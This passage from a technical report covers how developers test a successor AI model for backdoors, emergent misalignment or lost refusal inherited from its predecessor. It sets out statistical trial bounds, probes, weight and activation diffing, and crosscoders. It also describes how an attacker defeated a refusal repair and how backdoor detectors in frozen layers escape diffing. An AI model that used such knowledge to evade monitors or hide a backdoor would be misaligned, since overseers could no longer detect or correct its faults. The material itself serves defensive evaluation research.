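Suppose the successor fails none of the trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

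(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 5%. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Rare failures need far more trials.

| True failure rate | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Chance that 300 trials show none |
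|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 97% |

A 300-trial test will almost certainly miss a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. If people have a million conversations a day with the model, the behavior will occur about 100 times a day.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and this is often false. A developer might write 30 prompts and collect ten answers to each. If all ten answers to a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the test is worth closer to 30 trials than to 300, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%. A common correction for *m* answers per prompt is

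effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 and the bound is about 5.5%. If every trial succeeded, the results give no way to estimate ρ, so new prompts are generally a better use of money than more answers to old ones.

A scorer that misses failures also weakens the result. If it detects only half of them, 300 trials without a detected failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2%.

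The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt the developer tested. In the owl experiment by Vo and colleagues, none of the 180 answers under an empty system prompt mentioned owls, which would put the bound at about 1.7% at best. Under the default prompt, the same models mentioned owls at more than ten times that rate.

#### When the clean control fails too

Often the control makes some of the same mistakes, so the developer has to compare two rates. In the earlier spam example, the successor let through 30 of 1,000 messages with the odd phrase and the control let through 5. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

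√(0.03 × 0.97/1,000 + 0.005 × 0.995/1,000) ≈ 0.6 points

so the difference is more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. If the control had let through 20 messages, the difference would be 1 point with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 2.4, which leaves it unclear whether the backdoor had any effect. To detect a difference between 3% and 2% reliably (80% of the time), the developer would need about 3,800 trials on each model.

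### Testing internal signals

A successor can pass all these tests and still carry information about the old behavior. The developer can check for this by training one probe on the successor and another on the clean control, using the same settings and the same examples with and without the suspected trigger or habit. Training a probe takes minutes once the signals are available.

The control takes more computation than the other checks, but it may not require a new base model. If the failure first appeared during the predecessor's fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the checkpoint saved just before that and repeat only the successor's training from there. If this training takes 5% as much computation as pretraining did, the control adds another 5%, compared with 100% for a new base model. If the failure began in pretraining, there is no earlier clean checkpoint, and the developer has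 to use the closest available model.

A high probe score is easy to misread without a control, as the unaligned base models in the refusal study showed. Even with a control, a probe detects only what its examples represent, and the successor may not use the information the probe finds. A positive result therefore justifies further tests but does not prove a fault.

Developers who use probes to monitor deployed models have another reason to test them on a successor. A probe that worked on the predecessor may still rank requests correctly but have its cutoff in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues tried to fix this on four damaged models by resetting the cutoff using only harmless prompts. Accuracy afterwards ranged from 45%, which is useless for monitoring, to 97%. An inherited monitor therefore needs testing on both harmful and harmless prompts before anyone relies on it.

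When the developer plans to publish the weights, a relearning test on the successor and the control belongs here too.

### Comparing the two models directly

Probes require a suspicion to test. Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find differences that nobody has specified in advance.

#### Differences in weights

The simplest method subtracts one model's weights from the other's. For any weight matrix, the change can be split into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest:

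*W*(successor) − *W*(predecessor) = *s*₁·*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂·*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Here *v*ₖ is a combination of incoming signals that the change responds to, *u*ₖ is what it adds to the output, and *s*ₖ is its strength. If training made one important change, it may show up in the first few terms.

Lee and colleagues tested this idea on models that had lost their refusal behavior. After short fine-tuning runs that changed only the attention weights, removing the two largest terms restored refusal in four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, ordinary variations in training weakened the repair, and an attacker who spread the change over more terms defeated it. Their detector, which looked for suspicious patterns in the terms' strengths, missed most of the cases in which the repair failed. Most of those misses came from ordinary attacks, not ones designed to evade the detector.

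Comparing the two models' weights takes little computing, but it works only when the models have matching weight matrices. The size of a change in the weights also doesn't reliably indicate how much behavior has changed.

#### Differences in signals

A developer can instead give both models the same text and subtract one model's internal signals from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this using only the first few tokens of random text. When they added the average difference to a model's signals while it wrote, the model produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data, although the random text was unrelated to that data. The method worked on models trained on false facts, data that causes emergent misalignment, and subliminal-learning data. An AI agent with access to these differences was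 much better than agents that could only talk to the model at working out what it had been trained on.

The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Commercial successors usually train on broad mixtures of data, so the method would probably find less in them than in these narrowly trained research models.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a related approach to study emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's signals into many features of which only a few are active at once, to look for features that became more active after bad fine-tuning. One feature, which they linked to toxic characters, controlled the misbehavior most strongly, and its activity helped predict which models were misaligned. Once the autoencoder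 exists, a developer could track a feature like this from one model to the next with little extra work.

#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each text *x*, it computes one set of feature activities *f*ᵢ(*x*), most of them zero, and uses it to reconstruct the signals of both models:

predecessor's signals ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)·*p*ᵢ

successor's signals ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)·*s*ᵢ

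Each feature has one direction in the predecessor, *p*ᵢ, and one in the successor, *s*ᵢ. Their lengths show which model uses the feature:

share = ‖*s*ᵢ‖ / (‖*p*ᵢ‖ + ‖*s*ᵢ‖)

A share near 0 means only the predecessor has the feature, a share near 1 means only the successor does, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. A researcher then guesses what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

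Early crosscoders produced many false differences between models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many features that seemed unique to the chat model also existed in the base. The usual training penalty grows with the lengths of both *p*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ, so when a feature is weak in one model, the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking that model's direction to zero. A concept that both models share can also end up as two separate features, one for each model. Using a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activities per batch of text greatly reduced both problems. The remaining chat-only features included some for false information, personal questions and particular kinds of refusal.

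Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to models with different designs in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They reserved some features for each model in advance, which makes real differences easier to isolate. Without specifying what to look for, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama chat model and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B. The method could help developers whose only available control model has a different design from the successor.

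#### Inheritance is what the models have in common

Comparing a successor with its predecessor is poorly suited to finding inherited traits, because diffing detects what changed between the two models. If a backdoor's trigger detector sits in frozen layers, the two models' signals there are identical and the difference is exactly zero. In a crosscoder, the detector would have a share of about 0.5, like thousands of harmless features.

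The developer can avoid this problem by comparing the successor with a clean control instead. A trigger detector found only in the successor would stand out, along with any other differences between the two. The developer can also find the features that are active when the predecessor misbehaves and check whether they are still present in the successor. Finding these features requires a known failure but no control, though a control would still help show whether they are unusual.

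Diffing takes more work than the other checks because people or other models have to interpret the results. A crosscoder also has to process a large amount of text from both models, and it may never form a feature for a rare trigger if that text doesn't include the trigger. So diffing seems most useful for generating hypotheses. If it finds a feature for flattery, for example, the developer can then test for flattery with ordinary prompts.

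### The case against extra checks

The cost objection is strong for small developers. Wei and colleagues counted 243,502 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. If each needed 12,000 trials, the total would be about 2.9 billion, mostly for hobby projects and experiments that hardly anyone uses. The Commission's high threshold for modifiers is a sensible response, even though the amount of computation is a poor measure of changed behavior. A better rule might scale the checks with the number of users and the possible harm. It could also shift more of the testing to the developer of a popular base model, who can test it once and publish the results for everyone who builds on it.

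False alarms can also do harm. With a 5% false-alarm rate, comparing the successor with its control in 40 combinations will produce two false alarms on average, and at least one 87% of the time. Retesting each flagged combination on new prompts cuts the expected number to 0.1. But when real faults are rare, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 successors have an inherited fault, and the whole set of checks catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The checks would flag 18 faulty models and 49 sound ones, so nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false. A developer who treated every alarm as proof of a fault would delay or damage many good models, since retraining to remove a harmless signal could easily do more harm than leaving it alone.

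The more basic objection is that a successor should be judged on its behavior alone. If two models respond identically to every input, users have no reason to care that one reuses layers from a model that misbehaved. The bird classifiers still detected the background after retraining, but this did little harm once the new head mostly ignored the background. A rule against retained information would have rejected these classifiers needlessly.

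The argument works for two models that *always* behave identically, but a tester sees only a sample of their behavior, and ancestry affects what the sample implies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a successor has inherited a fault that appears in 1% of trials, and a 1% chance that an unrelated model has the same fault. Both pass 300 trials. A faulty model would do so 4.9% of the time, so the remaining chance of a fault in the successor is

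(0.30 × 0.049) / (0.30 × 0.049 + 0.70) ≈ 2.1%

For the unrelated model, the same calculation gives 0.05%. The successor is about 40 times more likely to have the fault, despite identical test results, and would need about 670 clean trials to reach the unrelated model's level. The starting probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a developer can take ancestry into account and still judge models on behavior. Here that means running roughly twice as many trials of one test, for a fault the developer already knows to look for.

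Internal tests are harder to justify on the same grounds. For a model that stays on the company's own servers, they are mainly worth running when a failure would be serious and too rare or too well hidden for ordinary trials to find. But if the company publishes the weights, other people can change the model's behavior, so a relearning test also tests the behavior of models they could make from it.
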